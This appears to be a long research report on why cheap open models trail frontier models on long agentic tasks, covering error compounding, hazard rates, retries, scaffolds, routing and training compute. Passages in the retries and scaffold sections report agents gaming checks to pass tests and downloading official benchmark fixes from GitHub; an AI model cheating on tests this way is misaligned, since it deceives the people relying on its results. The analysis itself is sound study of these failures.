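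Agents succeed more often when they repair all their errors, though the link is less strict than the formula implies. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired only some, and 20.6% where they repaired none. The successes without any repairs show that some errors were harmless. The comparison may overstate the benefit of repair, because errors are probably easier to repair on easier tasks.

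Better agents are not necessarily much better at noticing their mistakes. In office workflows of more than 60 steps, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) compared agents whose success rates from a clean start differed by 48.8 percentage points. When they continued from their own failed runs without hints, the rates at which they noticed the error differed by only 2.8 points. Most failures began with a poor decision that triggered no error message. Such mistakes stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. On these tasks, the stronger agent's advantage seems to come mainly from making fewer mistakes.

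The formula also assumes that errors are independent. When errors cluster, using the average error rate gives a 50% length that is too short, because the extra errors fall in runs that have already gone wrong. In the software engineering figures, the error rate is 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. If only the previous step matters, about 4.8% of steps will be wrong in the long run, and the formula gives a 50% length of 14 steps for that average. But an agent that has made no mistakes has only a 3.0% chance of making one at the next step, so it has an even chance of completing about 23 steps without an error.

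Differences between tasks have a similar effect. Suppose a model succeeds at 99.9% of the steps in half of its tasks and 98% of the steps in the other half. If each task takes 100 steps, the model completes 52% of them, whereas it would complete 35% if every step had the average success rate. If each task takes 1,000 steps, it still completes 18%, almost all from the easier half, whereas at the average rate it would complete practically none. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

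### Whether agents have a half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding argument to METR's time horizons. A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent's hazard is constant for each minute a person would need for the task. Its 50% horizon h is then a half-life, and a task that takes a person t minutes succeeds with probability

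P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

A constant hazard gives a success rate of the same form as pⁿ, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that finishes half of its one-day tasks should finish a quarter of its two-day tasks. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord found that the constant hazard fitted METR's data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one fewer parameter.

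Human results did not fit a constant hazard rate. People succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours, where a constant rate would give 0.4%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that mixing people of different ability could produce the same result.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard after a new analysis fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

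P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted values of k were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI models (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
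| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The lower k raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks but shortens the tasks a model can do with high reliability. For a model with a ten-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is about nine minutes with a constant hazard and about half a minute with k = 0.6. According to Ord, METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the new curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Nobody therefore knows how long a task current agents can do with 99% reliability.

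The value of k changed little as models improved, which is consistent with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that a single slope fits all models. This suggests that stronger models have lower hazards throughout a task and are not especially resistant to failure late in it.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's success curves can't establish that hazards fall during a task. If every task has a constant hazard, low for some tasks and high for others, then as length increases, agents soon fail almost all the high-hazard tasks, and most of the remaining successes come from low-hazard ones. The combined curve flattens as if the hazard were falling, even though it stays constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves that the usual curves also fit hazards that rise during each task.

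Under some assumptions, repeated runs of the same task can separate these cases, because they show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao found no sign of falling hazards in METR's repeated runs. The main analysis pointed to rising hazards for nine of the ten most capable models on the revised suite, but for none of the ten when it included only tasks that METR had timed people on.

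Even these results depend on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 steps and 48 steps, with the same first 24 steps in both. It got all of those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the shorter chains, but in only 573 of 800 on the longer ones. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48.

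The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. When Qwen3-8B received the second half of a chain as a separate task with the correct starting value, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

So a short test can understate how often a model will fail at the same steps within a longer task. If this effect is stronger in small or open models than in frontier models, it would widen the gap between them on long tasks. Zhao's experiment doesn't show whether it is, because it included no closed model and arithmetic chains are far simpler than agent work.

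### Which failures depend on model size

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, sorted the failures of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models into seven kinds. The study collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Four kinds also occur on short tasks: misreading the environment, misreading the instructions, making false assumptions and planning badly. The other three belong mainly to long ones:

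- ignoring an instruction that is still in the text, such as buying a refurbished product after the user asked for a new one
- building on an earlier mistake
- losing information that no longer fits in the context

In all four settings, success fell sharply once tasks passed a certain length. Planning errors were especially damaging, because they often came early and affected everything after them. A language model sorted the failures, and its labels agreed well with a human expert's on 40 failed runs, though two experts agreed with each other less closely.

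Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. Their experiments can't settle this, because they did not compare similarly trained models of different sizes. Other studies give some evidence on this question for particular kinds of failure.

In the running-total experiment, larger models made fewer slips on simple steps and lost less accuracy over a long text. But *Staying on Task* (2026) found that neither a larger model nor a longer supported context ensured reliable work. It tested models on tasks that require working through every item in a long input, such as sorting a list of codes. On average, performance fell by 62.8% as inputs grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. On the sorting task, models often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong codes, so they had understood the task but misread the input.

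Whether a model runs out of context depends more on its design and scaffold than on its parameter count, since some small models accept as much text as the largest open ones.

Poor decisions early in a task may be the hardest failures to remove. *Locating Hidden Failures* traced the first mistake in 1,122 runs and found that failures began with reasoning and planning errors, which led to most of the faulty actions. Thinking longer about a decision may not help. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices whose effects appear only in later work. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting changed accuracy by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 points for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models reasoned longest about the choices they most often got wrong, probably because the information needed to settle those choices did not exist yet.

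Some failures look more like bad habits than a lack of ability. On the terminal tasks of Huang and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna submitted unchecked work within three turns in 18% of runs, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 20%. GLM also broke its terminal session in 13% of runs, often by using a setting that closes the session as soon as any command fails. MiMo-V2.6-Flash rarely submitted too early, but it ran out of time or turns in 33% of runs. Training could plausibly correct such habits without making the models larger.

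Training on good examples still left one very small model with low scores. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 4,941 samples of six stronger models' work on the team's tasks. Its score rose from 2.6% to 4.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and from 3.4% to 9.1% on an easier set of tasks. DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Qwen3-8B is more than a year older, so its size may not be the only reason for the gap.

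## How far retries, bigger token budgets and better scaffolds close the gap

Users can run a model again, give it a larger token budget or put it in a better scaffold without changing its weights. If these methods worked well enough, a cheap open model could match a frontier model on long tasks and still cost less.

### Running a cheaper model twice

Suppose a model completes a task with probability p on each attempt, and one attempt tells nothing about the next. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to p_frontier, a frontier model's success rate on a single attempt, gives the number of attempts needed:

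n = ln(1 − p_frontier) / ln(1 − p).

*Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, a LessWrong post, applied this formula to METR's original task suite. It concluded that two runs of a Chinese open model usually match the leading American model of the same period and still cost less. The fitted curves for two such pairs of models give the same result.

| Open model | Closed model | Task length | Closed model, one attempt | Open model, one attempt | Attempts needed if independent |
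|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | o3 | 20 minutes | 80% | 57% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | o3 | 92 minutes | 50% | 33% | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 minutes | 80% | 66% | 1.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 50% | 20% | 3.2 |

Two attempts are enough in every row but the last. However, a commenter on the post doubted that attempts are independent. If they were, two attempts would also raise o3's success rate on 92-minute tasks from 50% to 75%, and the closed models would be far more capable than their horizons suggest.

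METR's results for GPT-5 show that repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50% with one attempt. A second attempt raises this to 58%, compared with 75% if attempts were independent. A third raises it to 63%, and further attempts can't raise it above 67%.

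If R1-0528's results followed the same pattern, two attempts would not be enough to match o3. Suppose it always solved a sixth of the 92-minute tasks, solved another third half the time, and never solved the remaining half. It would succeed 33% of the time with one attempt, as its curve predicts, and 42% with two. It would approach o3's 50% only with many more attempts.

Some tasks that a model fails in six straight runs may still be solvable with more retries, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a task has a 74% chance of failing six times in a row. But solving such a task would take 20 attempts on average.

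After the objection, the post's author looked at METR's results for individual tasks and called the original method flawed. Beyond a certain task length, Kimi K2 almost always failed, including on tasks that the closed models sometimes solved. The author still expected retries to help on tasks that both models can complete.

Newer models show the same dependence between attempts. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran six open models and Claude Opus 5.5 on 45 software fixes from SWE-bench Verified, nearly all estimated to take a person one to four hours. When they reran a model with nothing changed, the outcome differed on a median of 13% of the tasks. On average, the second run succeeds in half of those cases, so a second attempt raises the share of tasks solved by six or seven percentage points. If attempts were independent, a second one would add 25 points for a model that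 solves half the tasks.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best among the open models, solving 27 of the 45 tasks (60%). With a typical gain from a second attempt, it would reach about 67%. Opus 5.5 solved between 80% and 84% in a single run.

### Recognising and paying for a success

Retries help only if there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded. Choosing an attempt at random gives the same success rate as running the model once. In programming, automatic tests can often identify a successful attempt, but agents sometimes fool them. harryfloyd reports in *Your Benchmark Measures a Sprint. Your Agent Runs a Marathon* that agents tried to game the checks in 13.8% of runs on SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 programming tasks that each take several hours. Retrying until the tests pass also gives the model more chances to pass by cheating.

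harryfloyd compares prices by dividing the cost of one attempt by the success rate. On SWE-Marathon, GLM-5.2 solved 13% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 26%, so GLM-5.2 needs about eight attempts per success and Opus 4.8 needs about four. GLM-5.2 is therefore cheaper per success only if each attempt costs less than half as much. Open models don't always cost less, since Kimi K3 cost more per office task than Opus 4.8.

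This calculation is sound when the user has many different tasks and wants the most successes per dollar, but it is misleading for someone who needs one particular task solved. If GLM-5.2 always solves the same 13% of tasks, all eight attempts at any other task will fail.

### One long run or several short ones

Hu and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total GPU hours. They tested GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on six of their tasks in speeding up AI infrastructure. Each model had one run of 12 or 24 hours, two runs of half that length, and four runs of a quarter that length. For each option, they counted the best score on the private tests.

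The single long run won nine of the 12 comparisons. The advantage depended on how many parts the work involved.

| Kind of task | Best of four short runs, as a share of the long run's score |
|---|---|
| Single calculations | 102.6% |
| Components made of several parts | 96.9% |
| Whole training or serving systems | 77.3% |

This comparison used the private tests to pick the best short run, so a successful run was never missed. The short runs still lost all four comparisons involving whole systems. A fresh start throws away what the agent has learned about the system, which probably matters more when the parts affect one another. In four of the 12 comparisons, the short runs were ahead when their time ran out, but the long run later overtook them.

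The result also depended on the model. Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three. Hu and colleagues did not test an open model in this experiment, so it is unknown which strategy suits open models. But retries seem to be most competitive on the most self-contained tasks, which weakens the argument for cheap retries on long agentic tasks.

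### Bigger token budgets

In METR's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, most of the models' horizons levelled off as they used more tokens. METR (2026) reported a similar result for a closed model in February 2026, when raising the token limit for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed a preliminary estimate of its horizon.

To draw these curves, METR counts every run still unfinished at a given number of tokens as a failure. In a comment on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that this shows only what happens when an agent is cut off early. An agent that knew it had a small budget might work differently and achieve more. The curves therefore probably understate what models can do with small token budgets.

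The flat part of a curve shows that most runs had ended by then, and a higher limit doesn't help an agent that has already submitted its work. Making the agent continue can help more than raising the limit. In three runs that Hu and colleagues selected as examples, the scaffold told the agent to keep going after it declared that it had finished. GLM 5.3 Flash then improved its score by 24.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 14.0% and GPT-6 Astra by 7.3%.

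Across all 25 tasks, Qwen 3.8 Flash made a median improvement of 10.8% in the second half of its time, compared with about 2.4% for Astra and 2.5% for Opus 5.5, the leading closed models. Extra time may therefore help a model more if it works less efficiently at first, but it did not change the ranking.

If a model's score levels off below the frontier's, no budget is large enough to close the gap. In a July note, METR (2026) describes measuring ability by either the score at which a model levels off or the cost of reaching a fixed score. That cost is finite only for models that can reach the score, so a cheap model can have an excellent result at a modest score and no result at a higher one.

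*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates how many extra tokens can make up for less training. To score 70% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations used 111,300 tokens. The best models trained with a tenth as much compute used 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. That is a difference of about 1.2 orders of magnitude, although the paper gives it as 1.4. The compute used to answer the questions would rise less than 14-fold if the model with less training were also smaller, since each token would then take less compute.

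This exchange rate comes from short questions and probably gets worse on harder work. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, an easier test of tool use, the smaller model gained more. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only two models with three settings each. If it holds, extra tokens help small models most on tasks where they are already close to the frontier.

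### Changes that help one model and not another

Scaffolds offer more options than budgets because a designer can change the instructions, the tools or how the agent keeps notes. Karmakar and Chatterjee tried four changes on their graded tool-use tasks.

| Change | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that it must call the submission tool | Ministral 3 8B went from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5 on one planning task | Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 32B, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini stayed at 0 of 5 |
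| Doubling GPT-5's step limit | One planning task, from 1 of 9 to 4 of 9 | The other nine tasks in the two hardest grades |
| Turning off reasoning in Qwen3 models | The 32-billion-parameter model gained 12 points on two-call tasks | The 8- and 14-billion models lost 9 and 12 points on the same tasks |
| Separating planning, acting and submitting | No model | Gemma lost 5 points, Qwen3 32B 6, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B 14 and Ministral 3 8B 33 |

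Each successful change removed one obstacle. Ministral was already making the right tool calls on its planning task, but it wrote the answer as ordinary text instead of submitting it. The other models failed before reaching that point, so the reminder to submit could not help them. GPT-5 ran out of steps only on the task where the higher step limit helped. On the other tasks, it stopped early or hardly started.

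The planning prompt, the most plausible general remedy, did the most harm. Ministral called no tools while planning, as instructed, but then wrote out an answer and never moved on to the next phase. Developers therefore have to find out how a particular small model fails before changing its scaffold, and do so again when they replace the model. The tasks were short and used simple tools, so the effects may differ in size on longer tasks.

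### The same models in different scaffolds

Liu and Han tested whole scaffolds rather than single changes. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long instructions and special file tools, and both shorten the record of the work when it grows too long. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and never shortens the record. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45, as a range where runs were repeated. Faults left two of the Qwen3.8-27B runs with 43 and 44 tasks instead of 45.

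| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10–11 | 13–15 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19–20 | 17–18 | 14–17 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 19–22 | 18–20 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21–23 | 22 | 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 23–24 | 24–26 | 21–24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23–24 | 20–21 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36–37 | 37 | 38 |

No scaffold brings an open model close to Opus 5.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained the most from a change of scaffold, solving six or seven more tasks in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, but it still solved nine fewer than Opus 5.5 did in its worst run. Changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the same model in the same scaffold, while changing the model altered 26%.

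These open models are small or cheap, so the table is weak evidence of how K3.1 Pro would compare. The tasks are also public. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access, but the models might still have seen fixes in training.

The scaffold had a larger effect on cost. GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. For Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. Someone using a cheap model can lose much of the saving by choosing an expensive scaffold.

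Other studies found much larger effects on success. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold made for software and 34% in a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. *Mingbird* (2026), which presents a scaffold for models small enough to run on a personal computer, cites differences of up to 28 points on GAIA, a test for general assistants. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark.

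These findings are compatible if a bad scaffold can greatly lower a good model's score but good scaffolds differ little from one another. In one case that Liu and Han cite, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full adapter, which fits this explanation well. A poorly supported open model could therefore gain a lot from a proper set-up, but further improvements to the scaffold seem to bring much less.

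### Whether frontier models gain as much

harryfloyd argues that long tasks depend mainly on the system around the model: a program that checks its work, a planner that keeps the goal in view, and a way to recover after a failure. In this view, such a system improves a cheap model's chances more than extra parameters would. But it improves a frontier model's chances further still, because the company that trains the model also adapts the scaffold to it.

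Checking work along the way and redoing failed parts could greatly reduce the number of steps a model needs to finish a long task. A model that gets 95% of steps right finishes a 40-step task 13% of the time, so it needs nearly eight full attempts per success on average, or about 310 steps. It gets through a ten-step block 60% of the time, so if the scaffold checks each block and repeats any that fail, the model finishes in about 67 steps on average.

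This saving assumes that a check catches every mistake at the end of its block and that attempts at each block are independent, and neither assumption is safe. In the office workflows of *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, 60% of the mistakes surfaced only at the final step, so checks along the way would have missed them. If the model cannot do one of the blocks, retrying that block does not help.

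The evidence does not suggest that frontier models gain more because their makers adapt the scaffolds. In February, METR compared its own general scaffolds with the developers' products. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resampled estimates, no better than chance, and GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex in only 14.5%. In Liu and Han's experiment, Opus 5.5 solved as many tasks in mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code.

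The evidence that weaker models gain more from better scaffolds is also mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. When 80% of the available credit counted as a success, weaker models' results varied more across scaffolds, with a correlation of −0.73 between a model's average score and this variation. When only full credit counted, the correlation was +0.16, which is negligible with ten models. A good scaffold may therefore help a weak model get most of the way through a task without helping it finish.

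So far, it appears that anyone can use scaffolds to improve a model's performance. They can raise an open model to a given level, but a frontier model in an equally good scaffold usually stays ahead.

### Sending only the hard work to a larger model

A system can give a small model the easy parts of a job and call a larger model for the rest, provided the system can identify which parts are easy.

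In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) first measured where a small model falls behind by running 36 open models in mini-SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The clearest comparison is between GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) and GLM-4.7 (355 billion). The last column shows the larger model's odds of success divided by the smaller one's.

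| Estimated human time | Tasks | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.7 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 62% | 77% | 2.1 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 36% | 68% | 3.8 |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 2% | 36% | about 24 |

This ratio rises with task length, which suggests that the smaller model's success rate falls more steeply. If both rates fell equally steeply, as they do in a METR-style curve with one slope for all models, the ratio would stay the same. Both models have the same developer and scaffold, so this is better evidence about size than most comparisons. The last ratio is very uncertain, because it depends on a single success by the smaller model and each model attempted each task only once.

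Zhou and colleagues then used the recorded runs to simulate a cascade, in which GLM-4.7-Flash tries every task first and GLM-4.7 starts from scratch if the smaller model fails or takes longer than two hours. On the 466 tasks with complete records from both models, the cascade used 16.4% fewer GPU hours than the larger model alone. A system given each task's difficulty in advance would have saved 17.9%. The cascade solved 73.4% of the tasks, compared with 71.2% for the larger model alone, but it took an average of 84.5 minutes per task, compared with 41.6.

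The cascade used the benchmark's tests to decide whether the small model had succeeded. A user with weaker tests would accept some bad fixes or pay for the larger model more often. Almost all of the saving comes from the easier tasks. The small model solves hardly any tasks that take more than an hour, so a workload of such tasks would cost more with the cascade than without it.

Other systems choose a model during the task. In *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model explores the code for a few turns before the system decides whether to bring in an expensive one, because two problems with similar descriptions can require very different fixes, such as correcting a small typo or doing a major reorganisation. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026) trains a router to save the large model for the steps that matter most. If neither model can solve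 a task, the router learns to use the cheaper one.

Reported savings are larger when the system switches models between steps. *RSI-Router* (2026) matched or exceeded the large model's results while cutting costs by an average of 51.7%. In one software task, the large model found the relevant code and wrote the fix, and the small model checked it. *AgentRouter* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) cut costs by 72% while keeping 97.3% of the frontier model's quality. Its router chose the right model for 91% of the simplest steps but only 76–82% of the harder ones, where a wrong choice is more likely to spoil later work.

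In all of these systems, the large model still does the work that the small one cannot. Routing reduces the number of steps that need a frontier model, but a user who wants frontier results on long tasks still has to pay for one. The savings depend heavily on the task, and in *RSI-Router*'s own tests the reduction ranged from 8.1% to 82.2%.

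## Whether the remaining gap takes more training compute to close

Retries, larger budgets, scaffolds and routing change how people use a model, and none of them has brought a cheap open model level with a frontier model on long tasks. Most of the remaining gap therefore probably comes from training. More compute is the only way to close it if ability on long tasks rises with training compute and nothing else can substitute for that compute. There is reasonable evidence for the first claim, but the second is much weaker.

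### How horizons rise with compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, proposed a simple model of the link. It treats the time horizon Y as a function of A × C, where C is training compute and A measures how efficiently the developer's algorithms use it. A developer who doubles A can reach the same horizon with half the compute. If the relationship is a power law,

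Y ∝ (A × C)^γ.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, which means that with the same algorithms, ten times as much compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much compute, and tripling it takes about 11 times as much.

They tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Each family's developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within each family and benchmark. Correcting for the balance between parameters and data raised this to 95%. The correction matters because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text.

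The fit is good, but it covers only two model families, both from 2024. The researchers inferred the Qwen horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does. The curves also flatten slightly among the largest models, which may mean that extra compute brings smaller gains at that size.

In this model, compute also helps indirectly, because researchers need it for the experiments that improve A. With the paper's values, larger training runs and better algorithms contribute about equally to the growth in horizons. Followers can copy the better algorithms without repeating the experiments that led to them. If an open developer has a tenth of a closed developer's compute, the model implies the following gaps.

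| Source of the open developer's algorithms | Closed model's horizon relative to the open model's | Lag if horizons double every 3.6 months | Lag if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the frontier's algorithms | 2.8 times | 5 months | 11 months |
| Finds its own, with a tenth of the experiments | 7.7 times | 11 months | 21 months |

The figure of a tenth is only an illustration, but the gaps in the first row are close to those observed for open models. They also stay constant as long as the open developer keeps the same share of the compute. A steady lag is therefore compatible with a gap caused by compute.

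### If compute growth slows

In this model, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. They project that AI models will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend continued. If extra compute also brings diminishing gains, the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

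These forecasts assume that experiments, not researchers, limit the search for better algorithms. When the model also accounts for human researchers, halving compute growth still slows horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. But the model explicitly excludes the possibility that AI does the research and progress accelerates without more compute.

The forecast dates already look too late. The best models had a horizon of about a working week in November 2026, according to Faisal's report on METR's update. A one-month horizon, or about 170 hours of work, is roughly two doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach it around the middle of 2027, about two years earlier than even the no-slowdown forecast. Either compute has grown much faster than it did up to 2025, or horizons have risen for other reasons.

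Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and finishing the product. This would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster for OpenAI from around 2030 to around 2035. Developers with smaller clusters would meet these delays later, so open developers could narrow the compute gap with the frontier if they could pay for the extra compute.

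### Reinforcement learning and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A common explanation for the faster growth in horizons is that developers scaled up reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training compute, scaling it up tenfold raises the total by only 9%. When it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. On this argument, developers got several years' worth of gains in 2025 and 2026 with little extra compute, and growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

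Epoch AI found a pattern that fits this explanation. On three of its four measures of ability, models that reason before answering made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as models that do not. But developers scaled up reinforcement learning, reasoning and inference compute within the same few months, so the data don't show how much each contributed. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. We would expect this exception too under the explanation, because recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on work with tools, and WeirdML does not allow tools.

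If the explanation is right, open developers had a temporary advantage because they could afford large increases in reinforcement learning while it was cheap. As reinforcement learning becomes expensive, a larger budget should matter more again.

K3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher than K3 on the Intelligence Index, which shows how much an open developer can gain from this stage without repeating the pretraining. Kimi describes joint reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. On Moonshot's private test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%, a modest gain for work the training was meant to improve.

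More reinforcement learning may not account for all of these gains. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that Moonshot's launch post gives no details of training data or compute. The post also mentions mid-training, in which a developer continues training a model on selected text before reinforcement learning. Moonshot may therefore have improved K3.1 Pro partly by training it on better text.

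Moonshot's work on hacking gives a rare comparison of models trained with and without particular data. The model's ability to attack software rose steadily as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot then removed security-related data from both mid-training and reinforcement learning for the released version, which solved 81.0% of the tasks on an internal test within three attempts. A version trained with that data solved 90.5%, so removing it cut the odds of success by more than half. Maier still judges the released model to be much better at hacking than K3, which suggests that the broader training made a difference as well as the choice of data.

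The open models closest to the frontier are also among the largest. In Amazon's comparison, the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3.1 Pro beat the 1.1-trillion-parameter Ergo on six of nine tests, and Ergo beat the 594-billion-parameter Inkling 2 Small on all nine. But these results don't isolate the effect of size, because a company that can afford a larger model can usually afford more data and more reinforcement learning. K3 and K3.1 Pro are the same size but perform very differently.

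Comparing models from the same developer is more informative. GLM-4.7's advantage over the much smaller GLM-4.7-Flash was largest on the longest software fixes, but Inkling-Small performs about as well as the much larger Inkling.

### What can take the place of compute

Better algorithms are the clearest substitute for compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with an interval from about 2 to 37 times. At the central estimate, a developer with fixed compute could triple its models' horizon in a little under two years. That would be enough to match today's frontier models, but not to catch up if the frontier kept improving.

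Open developers have also kept pace better than their budgets would suggest. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their makers had for training and research. He expects open developers to keep doing well on established benchmarks because they have enough compute and plenty of talent.

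Outsiders often can't tell how much of even a single large advance came from compute. Claude Mythos Preview was a much bigger improvement than Anthropic's usual pace would have produced. Anthropic credits human research and keeps the details secret, while *Over eight months of progress in two* lists more training compute as another likely cause. Despite the secrecy, the open model K3.1 Pro matched the later Mythos 5 on the UK government's hacking ranges about four and a half months after Mythos 5's release.

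Distillation can greatly reduce the compute a developer needs to catch up with an existing frontier model, but someone must first train that model. Closing the gap this way therefore doesn't show that the frontier model itself could have been trained with little compute.

It is unclear how much Moonshot relied on distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the company of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model and of using advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. If both accusations are true, K3's results reflect both distillation and a large supply of compute, and they don't show how well the model would have done with only one of them.

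Interconnects says distillation helps but is "not a panacea", and that new restrictions on it would probably not determine how closely open models follow closed ones. K3's weak hacking results may show one limit of distillation, since closed models' filters block much of that work and so leave less to distill. Long tasks may be similarly hard to distill, because a finished program shows little about how the model found and fixed its mistakes.

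Training on good examples has helped small agents, but much more in some studies than in others. MiroThinker-1.7 is the same size as Tongyi DeepResearch, an older agent, but has better training and scaffolding. Those improvements made up about half of the gap between Tongyi DeepResearch and the closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro on BrowseComp, measured in odds of success.

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did much worse, still solving fewer than one task in ten after the training described in *CAFE* and by Huang and colleagues. A newer base model might have gained more, but the results suggest that training for agentic work needs to start from a fairly capable model. None of these experiments shows a small model learning to complete software projects that take a person days.

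### GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

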